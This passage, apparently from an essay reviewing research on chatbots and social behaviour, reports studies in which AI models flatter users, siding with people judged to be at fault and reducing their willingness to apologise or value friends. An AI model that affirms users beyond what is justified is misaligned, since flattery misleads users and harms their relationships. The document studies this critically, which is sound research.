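Blame may have mattered more because the tasks were similar. Participants who had just told ChatGPT to be ashamed of its work had to respond to a person whose work was also poor, and could easily reuse the same approach. Praise may also have improved people's moods by getting them better answers. Independent raters thought ChatGPT's answers improved more after praise than after neutral requests, but found no significant improvement for blame.

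Copying ChatGPT cannot explain the harsher emails, because the participants did the blaming. If they copied anyone, it was the researchers, who had given each group an example of the tone to use. A person who chooses to insult a chatbot might also be affected differently from one who is told to. Jamie was imaginary and the email came minutes later, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a manager treats real staff after months of scolding an assistant.

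### Being told one is right

An assistant can also affect how people treat each other by taking the user's side in a conflict. Researchers use the word sycophancy for an AI system's tendency to affirm users' views and actions more than is justified. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common this was by giving 11 AI systems 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the AI systems sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

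Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, and had reported two of them, with 1,604 people, in a 2025 preprint of the same name. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the forum's conflicts and read a reply that either defended or criticised their actions. In the other, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI system for eight rounds. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

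| Experiment | People | Effect of a sycophantic reply on feeling right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, probably because people already had firm opinions about them and knew things the AI system did not. Half a point on a seven-point scale is still a large effect for one conversation. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in them, compared with 50 per cent of those the AI had supported. A letter is closer to behaviour than a rating is, though writing one for a researcher takes less courage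 than sending it.

Cheng and colleagues compared a reply that took the participant's side with one that disapproved, so their results do not show how much each reply contributed to the difference. Some of it may have come from criticism making people more contrite. The researchers had considered adding a neutral reply, but found that people often took neutrality as approval. The comparison is still useful for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or an honest friend, because an honest friend might well object.

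Participants also thought the sycophantic replies were better and were more willing to return for advice. The assistant's approval may therefore reward people for using it again, just as likes can reward them for posting.

### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* suggests that people who get used to a passive chatbot partner may find it harder to deal with humans, who have wishes of their own. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in five studies with 3,075 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, they compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presented several perspectives.

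In one study of what kinds of support people wanted, participants valued understanding and reassurance much more from friends and family than from AI. But a sycophantic assistant was good at providing both. In another study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic assistant or a different one, then predicted how a conversation about it with someone close to them would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand. They were also more likely to feel they had already discussed the problem enough.

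The longest study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those with an assistant talked to it 12 times about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do harm. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic assistant became more inclined to take personal problems to it instead of to friends and family. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

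However, they spent no less time with other people and felt no less understood by them. People with the neutral assistant felt more understood by humans than by AI, by 0.56 points, but with the sycophantic assistant this gap was only 0.13 points. Statistically, the smaller gap accounted for about 41 per cent of the fall in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that an assistant that understands people without their having to make any effort can make friends seem less satisfying. This is plausible, but the researchers only assigned the assistants and did not control the gap itself, so something else may have changed both the gap and satisfaction.

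The difference in satisfaction is only 0.19 points, and the measure was exploratory. Another group had no assistant, but they completed surveys only at the start and end of the study, not the regular ones in between, so the result doesn't show whether the sycophantic assistant reduced satisfaction or the neutral one increased it. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether the effect would grow, or fade as the assistant became familiar.

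Ibrahim and colleagues tested 1,099 people and found that a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant, compared with a neutral one, did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more or make them worse at considering that person's perspective. Part of the effect in the earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues may therefore have come from the critical replies. But the two teams asked different questions, and someone can become less willing to apologise without blaming the other person more.

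Reducing sycophancy may also be unpopular. When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant without labels, 54.6 per cent preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice.

### Approval, advice or example

Imitation is a poor explanation for these effects of sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant listens patiently and finds something good in what the user did. A person who copied this behaviour would be more forgiving towards the other person in a quarrel, but participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues became less willing to make peace. The reply's tone, warm or machine-like, also made no detectable difference to participants' judgements, and neither did whether they thought a human had written it. If participants had been identifying with the assistant and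 copying its manner, one would expect both to matter.

Approval explains the results more easily. Someone uneasy about a quarrel wants to know whether to apologise, and a reply such as "You did what's right for you" removes the reason to apologise. Such a reply can work in the same way as moral justification. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so users had less reason to reconsider. Advice-taking probably contributed too, since the effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

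Users might still have learned from the assistant in Bandura's sense if they picked up a rule from its reasoning, such as "I owe nobody an apology if I meant well", and later applied it to other quarrels. Researchers could check for this by asking users to judge a stranger's conflict. Users who had learned the rule should excuse the stranger too, but if the assistant had only made them feel better about themselves, their opinion of the stranger should not change.

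To isolate imitation of an assistant's manners, researchers would need a different experiment, in which participants never talk to the assistant. They would watch it help someone else plan a journey, and that person would point out a mistake. One group would see the assistant admit the mistake at once, and the other would see it make excuses in an equally friendly tone. Participants would receive no praise, advice or practice, so these could not explain any difference between the groups.

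A day later, each participant would work on an unrelated task with a person who did not know which version they had seen. This person would point out a real mistake in the participant's work, and independent judges would score the participant's response. If people who had watched the assistant admit its mistake were readier to admit their own, they would have learned this from its example. A third group could watch a human travel agent behave in the same two ways, to test whether an assistant influences people as much as a person does. As in the 1965 Bobo doll experiment, the researchers could also reward everyone at the end for recalling what the assistant or agent had done.
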